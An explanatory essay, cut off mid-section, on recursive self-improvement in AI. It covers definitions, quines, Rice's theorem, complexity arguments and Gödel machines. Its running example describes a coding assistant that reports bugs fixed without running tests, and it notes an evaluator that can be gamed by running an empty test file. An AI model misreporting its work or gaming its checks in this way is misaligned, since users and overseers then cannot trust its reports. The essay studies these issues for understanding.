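# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems: whether a program can rewrite itself, what it costs, and when it should update

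## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a better version of itself, which then produces the next. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes this passage at length.

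Good's argument passes quickly over its last step. Even if a machine can design a better one, it remains open how much better the new machine would be and how much time and resources each round would take. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that the idea had no mathematics or algorithm behind it in the 1960s. Software now provides several candidate mechanisms, and telling them apart requires a rough picture of the parts of an AI system.

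### The parts of the system

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. People write programs as source code, which is text in a language such as Python, and other software translates that text into operations the processor can perform.

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike most software, they depend on their weights for nearly everything they can do. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, which the model's fairly short source code multiplies and adds to predict what text should come next. A separate program sets the weights during training. It gives the model text to predict or tasks to attempt, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. For a large model, this process repeats for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed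 during inference, so the model does not change however many questions it answers.

On its own, a model takes in text and puts out text, and carries nothing over from one run to the next. Engineers therefore wrap it in a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is ordinary code that holds the standing instructions (the prompt), keeps notes for later, connects the model to tools such as a file editor, and controls what happens in what order. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word "agent" for the combined system, in which a model with tools and memory runs in a loop, pursuing a goal until a stopping rule ends the loop.

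### Three places to make a change

Suppose a coding assistant edits a file and reports that a bug is gone without running the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether everything still works. When the user complains, the assistant runs the tests, finds that its edit broke something else, and repairs that too. The next day, in a new session, it again reports a fix without running the tests.

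Only the project changed on the first day. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) insist in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that repairing software is the assistant's ordinary work, and that even a clever repair may leave the agent that made it unchanged. Ending the habit requires a change in the assistant or in how its maker trains it.

The scaffold is the easiest place to start. The assistant can add "run the tests before reporting success" to its own prompt or stored notes, and the model will read that line at the start of every session and usually follow it. More reliably, the assistant can change the control logic so that the scaffold runs the tests after each change and keeps the session open while any fail, so the model doesn't have to remember to run them. Either edit may take a few minutes, a person can read it, and deleting it restores the old behaviour.

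The weights are the second place an improvement can be stored. Records of past sessions can serve as training material. A training program rewards the sessions in which the assistant ran the tests, and the weights shift until the model has the habit under any scaffold. The owner can no longer remove the habit by deleting a line, and restoring the old weights also discards everything else that round of training taught. Ren and colleagues' survey describes changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. Zhou and colleagues see a general pattern in which a lesson stored deeper in the agent can influence more decisions and becomes harder to trace or undo.

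The next layer is the training process. Suppose the assistant investigates why the model forgets, and finds that training rewarded any repair that looked right, whether or not the tests had run. It rewrites the reward rule. The assistant remains just as forgetful, but the next model benefits because it is trained under the new rule. This layer also includes the training data, the model's design and the speed of the training code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company asks each new Claude model to speed up training code as a standard exercise.

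### From self-modification to recursion

Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, settings or weights, for better or worse. An assistant that deletes its own testing tool by mistake has modified itself. Self-improvement is self-modification that lastingly raises performance on later tasks. The word "lastingly" excludes much of what people loosely call self-improvement. While working, an agent holds temporary state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, and typically discards it when the task ends. The assistant's correction on the first day was temporary in this way. Zhou and colleagues add that even a stored lesson counts only once the agent uses it in later work and a comparison with the agent's earlier version shows a gain.

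Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which is anything that scores the result, such as a set of tests, a human judge, or another model. The choice of evaluator matters. If it only counts how often the assistant runs tests, the assistant can get an excellent score by running an empty test file every ten seconds.

Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each improved version makes the next improvement, ideally better than the last version could. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test: self-improvement is recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. A robot that learns to grasp, the example in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), can fail this test. Its grip may get better with practice while the rule by which it learns stays the same, in which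 case the improvement is not recursive, however much the robot practices.

The coding assistant is harder to classify. Its job is to edit code, and its own scaffold is code. Once it routinely runs tests, it can also test the next edit it makes to itself, and fewer of those edits should break something. Getting better at its ordinary job may therefore make it slightly better at improving itself, even though nobody changed the improvement procedure. Researchers who require the improvement procedure itself to be rewritten would not count this as recursion, or would count it as a weak form.

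Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, have a compact notation for such loops. An agent is a pair $\mathcal{A}=(\theta,\Sigma)$, where θ (theta) stands for the weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The versions carry numbers, and an operator called IMPROVE produces the next one:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1}=\text{IMPROVE}(\mathcal{A}_{0:t};\,S_t)$$

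Here $\mathcal{A}_{0:t}$ means all the versions from the original (0) to the current one (*t*), so the operator can build on an older version instead of the current one. $S_t$ is the evidence available for the update, such as task results, records of what the agent did, criticisms and the outcomes of checks. For the forgetful assistant, $S_0$ would hold the logs of sessions that ended with failing tests, and IMPROVE would return $\mathcal{A}_1=(\theta,\Sigma_1)$, which has the same weights and one more line in its scaffold. The paper's experiments also keep θ fixed and change only Σ.

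The formula does not specify who or what carries out IMPROVE. It could be a team of engineers, a fixed script, or the agent $\mathcal{A}_t$. A better agent means a better improver only if the agent does at least part of the work. The pair also does not include the training process. Correcting a reward rule changes IMPROVE, but it changes the pair only once it leads to a new θ.

### One term, several meanings

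Published uses of "recursive self-improvement" differ so much that two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that leading AI companies define the term differently. Some count any case in which AI helps improve models, while others require AI to do all the work by itself.

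The programmer Simon Willison defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) fairly loosely, as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026). By that definition, RSI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthropic uses the term strictly, for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which the company says does not yet exist. OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) refers to both "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either, and states that people still set the company's research priorities.

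People also disagree about what the AI must work on. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects to applying the phrase whenever AI automates AI research. Lermen argues that when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it in 2008, he meant a single running AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. A forum post titled *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* draws a similar line between "easy" and "hard" versions. In the easy version, AI researchers replace the human ones and develop other, better AI. In the hard version, a system redesigns itself, changing more than its weights, and becomes more efficient while keeping its memories and goals. The hard version therefore assumes that the system's goals survive, while an AI that builds a different AI has no guarantee that the new one will share its goals.

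Chen and colleagues classify self-improvement by whether the standard of success stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. They surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classified nearly all of them as bounded, including many that use terms like "self-evolving". *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly, for a loop that improves an outside product, a robot's stored skills, and explicitly defines the term by improvement in the product.

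Whether a result counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Under Willison's definition, this is evidence of recursive self-improvement in progress. Under Anthropic's own, it is a step toward recursive self-improvement, and under Lermen's, it is a different phenomenon.

Different questions about self-improving software use different senses of "self-improvement". The narrow sense concerns one program and its own code. It applies when asking whether a program can rewrite its source code and whether it can prove in advance that a rewrite will help. In the middle sense, a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modification and uses the revised version in later rounds, which is the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026). People may build and supervise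 this loop. The middle sense applies to questions about what AI systems have gained so far, how much memory, time and computing an update takes, how updates go wrong and when to make them. Whether the gains compound is partly a question about whole companies, so it also needs the loose sense, since much of the relevant work mixes human and AI labour. The limiting case is a loop with no humans, which none of the companies in the Associated Press report claims to have reached.

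### Where the "self" ends

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, a question that is hardest to answer for a company developing AI. One model writes much of the code for the next, staff choose the experiments and decide which results to believe, and large numbers of chips do the training. This produces a new set of weights and leaves the old model unchanged, so if the self is the old model, it has not improved. The company has improved itself if we count it as the self, but so has a chip maker whose engineers design the next chip on computers that contain the last one, which nobody finds mysterious. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argues in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real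 world.

A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement refers back to itself, with no further philosophical implications. On this view, the loop can have many participants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows it to include AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. An older forum post, *is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, gives a small example in which two AIs edit each other's code but not their own, and the effect is something like recursive self-improvement of both.

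This seems enough to justify the word "recursive". It does less to justify "self", because almost any loop is closed if the system's boundary is drawn widely enough. Suppose the coding assistant proposes the new line for its prompt and its user approves it. If the boundary encloses only the weights and the scaffold, the approval comes from outside and the assistant has not improved itself unaided. If the boundary encloses the company that employs the user, the approval is internal. So is the money that buys more chips, which can make the next model better without any contribution from the last one. A claim of self-improvement should therefore state its boundary, what people do inside it, and what comes in from outside. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly requires anyone who claims an autonomous loop to specify the degree and location of human involvement. The boundary is easiest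 to draw around a single program whose source code is in a single file.

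## Can a program rewrite its own source code?

A program can rewrite its own source code with little effort. Source code is stored in a file, and an ordinary program can read and write its own file as easily as any other, unless someone has locked it.

Programs have been able to change their own instructions since the 1940s. Operators of ENIAC, an early American computer, had to reset switches and replug cables to give it a new job. In the stored-program computers that followed, instructions sit in the same memory as the data and take the same form, as numbers. The same number can mean "add" or be somebody's age, depending on whether the processor reads it as an instruction or as data. A program that can change the numbers in memory can therefore change its own instructions. Early programmers relied on this for routine work. To go through a list, a program would add one to the address inside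 its own "load" instruction and then run that instruction again.

### A program that contains its own text

A program can read its source code from its own file only if the file is there. It is less obvious that a program could produce its own text without reading anything outside itself. It would seem to need a full copy of the text plus the instructions to print it, which would make it longer than itself. For example, the Python program `print('print()')` prints only `print()`, with nothing between the parentheses. Adding the missing part to the quoted text makes the program longer, and it still doesn't print all of itself.

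The way out is to use one piece of text twice. Python can store a text under a name such as `s`, and the text can contain a gap, marked `%r`. The `%` operator fills the gap and puts quotation marks around whatever goes in, so `'I like %r' % 'tea'` produces `I like 'tea'`. The trick is to store a template of the whole program, with a gap where the template itself belongs, and then fill the gap with the template:

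```python
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

(In a template, a doubled percent sign produces a single one.) When this line runs, it prints an exact copy of itself. Programmers call such a program a quine, a name Douglas Hofstadter coined in 1979 after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

John von Neumann found the same solution in the late 1940s, for an imagined machine that builds a copy of itself from loose parts. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match the two designs part by part. Von Neumann's machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that runs both and attaches the new copy of the blueprint to the new machine. Like `s`, the blueprint serves once as instructions and once as material to copy. The machine's offspring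 inherit any change to the blueprint, as long as the change doesn't damage the parts that do the copying.

Printing is only one thing a program can do with its own text. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result, the recursion theorem. In plain words, a program can obtain its own description and compute with it. More exactly, for any computable procedure *f* that turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves just as *f*(*e*) does:

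$$\varphi_e=\varphi_{f(e)}$$

where φ with a program's name below it stands for what that program computes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) puts it in terms of machines: given any machine that takes a description as input, we can construct another that does the same job on its own description. Such a program could count its own characters, search itself for a slow loop, or write out an edited copy.

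Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version of the code. Without the limit, the simulation might never finish. The theorem guarantees that the program exists, but whether the modified version is better depends on the scoring and modification rules, which somebody has to supply.

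### A rewrite that helps

Suppose a program contains a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase of *n* steps, taking one or two at a time. The last move must start either one step or two steps below the top, so the function adds the counts for those two shorter staircases:

```python
def ways(n):
    if n < 2:
        return 1
    return ways(n - 1) + ways(n - 2)
```

This program is correct but wasteful. To find `ways(30)`, it computes `ways(28)` twice, `ways(27)` three times and `ways(26)` five times, and it makes about 2.7 million calls in total.

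Now give the program a routine for editing itself:

1. It times its own functions and finds that `ways` takes up most of the run.
2. It reads its source file and prepares a copy in which `ways` stores each result and looks it up the next time. In Python this takes two extra lines, one at the top of the file and one above the function.
3. It runs the old and new functions on the inputs 0 to 25 and compares both the answers and the times.
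4. If every answer matches and the new function is faster, it switches.

The new version makes 59 calls to compute `ways(30)`. It uses some extra memory to store results, and the gain lasts as long as the program keeps the new file. If the routine also finds and speeds up one of its own slow functions, its next search takes less time, which is a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

The idea of storing results came from whoever wrote the routine, and a routine that can make only this edit soon runs out of places to use it. The edit can also break a function. For example, a function that returns the current time would return its first answer forever. Step 3 would miss this error if it called the new function only once.

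The program can switch to the new code in two ways. The first is to replace the function in memory while the program runs. In Python, the program can reassign the function's name to a new function, so later calls use the new version without interruption. A call already under way continues with the old code, so old and new can briefly run side by side, and the change disappears when the program stops. The second way is to write a new file and restart. The restart is necessary because the running program loaded the old text when it started, so editing the file doesn't affect it. Restarting loses any unsaved work, but afterwards everything runs from one consistent text, and a copy of the old file makes it possible to undo the change.

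Self-modifying software was common long before language models. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection. This changes how the code looks but not the underlying algorithm.

Compilers are another example. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and programmers often write it in the same language it translates, so that it can translate itself. The standard build of GCC, a widely used compiler, has three stages. An existing compiler translates GCC's new source code, the resulting compiler translates the same source code again, and the compiler from that second stage translates it a third time. The build procedure then compares the second and third results, which should be identical, to catch errors.

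That check also shows why the process stops. The compiler may get faster by compiling itself, but the faster version applies the same list of optimisations, so it can't improve further until someone adds to the list. Yampolskiy describes a similar pattern for an optimising program applied to its own code, which might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. The percentages are illustrative.

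### Checking a rewrite

The staircase program tested its new function on 26 inputs and accepted it without testing any others. A checker that could correctly determine whether any rewrite keeps the old behaviour would be better, but Henry Rice ruled this out in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

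To prove this, suppose the checker exists, and take any program P. We can write a new version of `ways` that first runs P, discards the result, and then counts staircases as before. If P finishes, the new version still gives the right answers, only later. If P runs forever, the new version never answers. We could therefore use the checker on the new version to find out whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every P.

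In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give a more vivid proof that no checker can correctly judge every update to a self-improving system. By the recursion theorem, a candidate update can contain a copy of the checker and run it on the candidate's own description. The candidate then performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part comes close to restating Rice's theorem, but they also prove that even a randomized checker that errs at most a third of the time cannot exist. Nor can any procedure take an arbitrary source of proposals, always return an improvement when the source contains one, and never return a bad proposal. Hiding the checker's code may prevent a particular program from constructing the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists.

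These limits apply to a checker that must always finish and always be right about every possible program. Relaxing any of these requirements makes much more possible. For example, storing a function's results is safe if its answer depends only on its input and it has no other effects. A tool can search the code for operations that might break this condition and reject any function that contains one, though it will also reject some harmless functions. Compilers have long worked this way. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) cites their type systems, which restrict how people may write programs so that certain properties can be checked.

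Exact checking is also possible when the inputs are limited, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) points out for systems that accept only inputs of a fixed length. If the staircase program never has to handle more than 30 steps, it can test all 31 inputs.

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by imposing a time limit and a finite list of candidates. The checker runs each candidate for at most *T* steps and picks one that scores higher than the current version. The self-contradictory candidate now fails because it runs the whole checker inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps. The guarantee covers only what happens within the limit, so a program that gives the right answer one step late counts as a failure.

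*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to a system that keeps rewriting itself. Even if a property such as safety holds now, no general algorithm can decide whether it will still hold after the next rewrite. The paper concludes that a system cannot have both lasting, verifiable safety and unrestricted self-modification, but adds that self-modifying systems are not necessarily unsafe. A program that restricts itself to the kinds of rewrite it can check avoids this conflict, though it will have to pass up some good rewrites.

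### The information argument

Another objection is that a program cannot produce more information than someone put into it. This information is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a text *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because one short line of code prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

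Consider a closed, deterministic program P, meaning one that receives no data from outside and uses no randomness, and suppose each version writes the next. Version number *n*, however elaborate, has a short description: start with P and continue until version *n*. Therefore

$$K(P_n)\le K(P)+K(n)+c$$

where *c* is a constant for the instructions to run the process and count. Describing the number *n* takes little more than log₂ *n* bits, so after a million rewrites the program's complexity can have grown by only a few dozen bits plus the constant.

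People sometimes state the argument too strongly. Matt Mahoney's 2008 mailing-list post *Is there a model for RSI?* includes, among arguments against self-improvement, the claim that a machine cannot output another of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, quoted in McCabe (2008), *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, of a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in each copy. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines lie below any given level of complexity, so some descendant must be more complex than the first machine. This complexity grows very slowly. Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney later proved a logarithmic bound on such growth, and takes it to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

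That conclusion doesn't follow, because complexity is a poor measure of ability. The staircase program rewrote itself without outside data and cut the number of calls from 2.7 million to 59, while its complexity hardly changed. The forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argues more generally that this reasoning ignores running time, and that a program can improve itself by finding faster programs that do the same job.

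In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system cannot raise its own complexity, but argues that it can improve without doing so. Adding random bits to a program would raise its complexity without making it better at mathematics. He does accept that no closed program can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program finishes, for all programs up to a size much greater than its own complexity. But he expects actual programs to fall very far short of that limit, so they have plenty of room to improve.

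The best practical example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that became superhuman by learning only from the rules and from games against itself. A short description of the rules and the training method accounts for nearly everything in its weights, so by the complexity measure it learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses something. The standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who effectively knows the consequences of the rules already, but a system with limited computing power benefits from working them out. The paper proposes a new measure, epiplexity, for the structure that such a system can extract from data.

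A more recent version of the objection withstands these points but relies on a strong assumption. According to *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), a fixed closed program can produce unlimited apparent complexity but cannot achieve open-ended intelligence by itself. The proof assumes that every step of growth adds information that nobody could compress into the system's earlier history. AlphaZero needed no such information, although it only had to master a few games with fixed rules.

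Few AI systems are closed, and data from outside raises the limit by the amount of information it contains. Mahoney's post compares this to a brain, which is built from about ten million bits of genetic information but can learn about a billion bits. Similarly, a coding assistant receives error messages, test results and complaints that its original code could not have produced, however long it ran.

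Outside data raises the limit but does not give the program a way to use that data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a credible self-improving program also needs a process that proposes changes and judges them by something other than how well they reproduce the program's current output.

### Programs with no fastest version

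For some problems, a closed program's gains in speed could go on forever. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved the speed-up theorem, which states that for any computable degree of speed-up, there is a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that degree on all but finitely many inputs. With an exponential speed-up, for example, where the first program takes 2ᵏ steps, the second takes at most *k*. The second program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, so the problem has no fastest program.

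Blum's result offers limited encouragement for self-improvement. Blum constructed the problems for the proof, and the finitely many exceptions may include every input small enough to matter in practice. No general procedure takes a program and returns the faster one, so a self-improving program could have no reliable way to find a better version even when one is known to exist.

Everyday problems often require a minimum amount of work, however the program is written. To find the largest of a hundred unsorted numbers, a program has to look at all hundred. The staircase function can still improve a little, since a rule that roughly doubles *n* each round reaches `ways(30)` in about five rounds of arithmetic. But the number of digits in the answer grows in proportion to *n*, and no rewrite can avoid the time it takes to write them.

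### Yampolskiy's list of limits

Yampolskiy's survey lists more than a dozen further arguments against recursive self-improvement, of widely varying quality. One is a proposed proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then modifies itself and solves it. Since the modification was part of how it solved the problem, the program could solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. The mistake is to treat what a program could do after any amount of further work as something it can do now. The original staircase program could not have found `ways(100)` in a human lifetime, but the rewritten one finds it almost instantly.

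In another argument, Yampolskiy writes that a system needs all its memory to model itself, so none remains to record the result. This does prevent a program from running a complete live simulation of itself within its own memory, but rewriting requires much less. A program can read its source code without simulating every state it will ever pass through, and the staircase program had to examine only one function. A similar worry is that a system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. But improving a system doesn't require understanding all of it, and programmers regularly improve software that none of them understands as a whole.

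Physics limits speed and memory, but Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from those limits. Other limits are closer. Checkers, for example, is a solved game, so no program can improve on perfect play. If certain classes of problem are as hard as most computer scientists believe, programs will only ever find approximate solutions to large examples. Yampolskiy infers that further gains on these problems must come from hardware, but this seems too strong, because software can also improve by using better methods of approximation.

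The arguments that do apply to real systems are mostly about evaluation. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Almost any change to a general-purpose system involves such a trade-off, so someone has to decide what counts as better. It is also unclear how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. Bugs that are harmless at first are hard to detect, so they can accumulate across versions until they disrupt the program or its evaluation of later versions.

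The survey also lists Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. The theorem doesn't affect the staircase program, which relies on tests, but it is a serious obstacle for a program that changes itself only when it has a proof that the change will help.

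## Can a program prove that a rewrite will help before making it?

A program can sometimes prove that a rewrite will help, provided the rewrite is simple and the program starts with an exact description of itself and its task. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), designed a system that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

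### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is a problem solver, which works on the machine's task and doesn't have to be very good at it. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites together with proofs that they would help. A rewrite may replace either program.

A proof has to start from something, so the machine's code also contains a list of axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe:

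- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the time each instruction takes and the inputs that count as rewards
- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it reacts, with probabilities where it is uncertain
- the code the machine starts with
- the utility function, which turns the machine's goal into a number to maximize
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability

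The code can contain a description of itself the way a quine does, by using one text both as instructions and as data.

Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

$$u=E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here *t* is the current time step, *T* is the last one, *r*(τ) is the reward at step τ, and *E* means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

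The proof searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write the proofs. A proof technique can add an axiom to the proof or apply a rule of logic to earlier lines. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add the contents as a fact, which allows proofs to use data from outside the machine. These are the only ways it can add to a proof, so it can't write an invalid one. It also writes a candidate program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite.

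### The condition for switching

The machine runs *switchprog* only after proving that the expected utility of switching now exceeds the expected utility of going on searching. In Schmidhuber's notation,

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)]>u[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

where *s* is the state of the machine and *Env* is the state of its environment. The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, and if it is 0, the present code keeps running. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and preparing the switch take a moment. If *t*₁ has come too close by the time the proof is ready, the machine doesn't switch.

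Both sides of the inequality account for time. Installing the rewrite takes time in which the machine may earn no reward, which lowers the left side. On the right side, further searching uses processor time that the problem solver could have used, but may also find a better rewrite.

The machine doesn't have to calculate either side of the comparison, only prove which is larger. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If the machine will run for a long time, it may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the brief time it takes to install, even if nobody can calculate the machine's total reward. In another example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It could look for the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it will go hungry unless it leaves soon. It should therefore leave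 now and work out the details of the route later.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows why the machine can accept the first provable improvement, even though a much better one might be a minute away. If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the right side of the inequality includes the value of every rewrite it might find later and the time needed to find them. If waiting would be better on average, the inequality is false, and the machine cannot prove it from sound axioms.

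The same reasoning covers later rewrites. The new code will choose the next change, so the left side includes the consequences of that choice. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate program to improve how it improves itself. It can even change its utility function, but only if the change scores higher under the current one. This prevents it from adopting a goal just because it is easier to reach.

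The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that any rewrite is an improvement. The guarantee applies to a physical machine only if the axioms are also true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. If they understate how long an instruction takes, the machine may validly deduce from them that a slower program is faster.

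Someone also has to supply the axioms and the goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a program that simulates itself to match the Gödel machine and claims that the optimality guarantee carries over. The program still receives its axioms and utility function from outside, as data it can read but not change.

A switch is therefore "globally optimal" only compared with waiting, from time *t*₁ onwards, and only for a particular proof searcher and set of axioms. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search was worth the time it took.

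### A speed-up that costs more than it saves

Suppose a machine has 1,000 jobs to do and earns more reward the sooner it finishes them all. Each job takes 10 seconds. A rewrite that takes 20 seconds to install would cut this to 5, and the axioms imply that no program can do the jobs faster. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the machine looks for a proof before it starts work and finds one after 6,000 seconds.

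| | Search | Installation | Jobs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never search | 0 s | 0 s | 10,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Search, then switch | 6,000 s | 20 s | 5,000 s | 11,020 s |

The rewrite saves 5,000 seconds of work, but finding it takes 6,000 seconds and installing it takes 20, so the machine finishes 17 minutes later than if it had never searched. Once it has the proof, however, it should switch immediately, because it can't recover the 6,000 seconds and waiting would only delay it further. If it switches then, it finishes in another 5,020 seconds.

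With 100,000 jobs, the same search would save 500,000 seconds. The value of a proof therefore depends on how much work remains when the machine finds it.

A Gödel machine can partly remedy this by rewriting how it divides its time. It could give the proof searcher less time or delete it. But this rewrite also requires a proof. In the example, the machine would have to prove early on that the search will take more time than it saves, which is difficult without knowing how long the search will take.

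### Why no practical machine followed

Schmidhuber's initial proof searcher tries all possible proof techniques in rounds, giving the more probable ones more time. If a technique has probability *P* and needs *f* steps to write its proof, the whole search takes on the order of *f*/*P* steps.

That quickly becomes a very large number. Suppose the language for proof techniques has 16 instructions, all equally probable. A technique 10 instructions long then has a probability of about one in a trillion. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or 13 days on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. A 20-instruction technique that needs the same number of steps would take about 38 billion years to find. Schmidhuber correctly describes this search as having an optimal order of complexity in the usual sense of the term, because 1/*P* doesn't grow with the difficulty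 of the problem and the standard notation ignores constant factors.

The machine could speed up its searcher after an early success, or reuse old proof techniques in new ones. Its designers could also start it with useful theorems so that it needn't prove everything from scratch. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems to include. Three years later, in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2006) acknowledged that such optimal universal methods did not yet lead directly to practical problem solvers, because their initial overhead might be large.

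The optimality theorem works with any initial proof searcher, so a designer could replace the exhaustive search with something much faster. But a faster searcher doesn't help when no proof is available, and for changes to learned systems there usually isn't one. To prove that the coding assistant benefits from adding "run the tests before reporting success" to its prompt, the machine would need axioms about the bugs that users will bring and the quality of their tests. It would also have to establish how a model with billions of weights responds to the added line. The machine could run the model and record the output as a fact, but this would settle only one case.

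Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, make a similar point about learning systems whose evaluations are noisy. They replace the proof with statistical evidence of improvement, which is easier to get but guarantees less. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) contrasts Schmidhuber's approach with later systems that edit their own code and raise their benchmark scores without having to prove anything.

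Schmidhuber answers several objections to the Gödel machine. It doesn't need a predictable world, because its axioms can express uncertainty and it can prove statements about average reward. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every possible program, but the machine ignores the rewrites it can't judge. The theorem also concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, whereas the machine's life is finite.

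He is less convincing when he writes that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". Programmers improve software every day without such proof. They try a change, measure the result and keep it if it seems better. They sometimes make mistakes this way, but a machine that waits for proof would miss most of the improvements they find.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

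Even with a fast proof searcher and accurate axioms, a machine that relies on proof has trouble approving a new version that also relies on proof. Suppose a controller fills a water tank and opens a valve only when it has proved that the tank won't overflow. A faster controller with the same axioms and rule becomes available. Before handing over control, the old controller must prove that the new one will never let the tank overflow.

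The new controller opens a valve only when the axioms prove that doing so is safe. If everything the axioms prove is true, then it is safe whenever the new controller opens a valve. But the old controller can't prove that everything its axioms prove is true, so it can't rely on this argument.

Martin Löb published the theorem behind this difficulty in 1955. Write □*P* for "the system can prove *P*" and ⊢ for "the system proves". For any system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic,

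$$\text{if}\;\vdash \Box P\rightarrow P,\;\text{then}\;\vdash P$$

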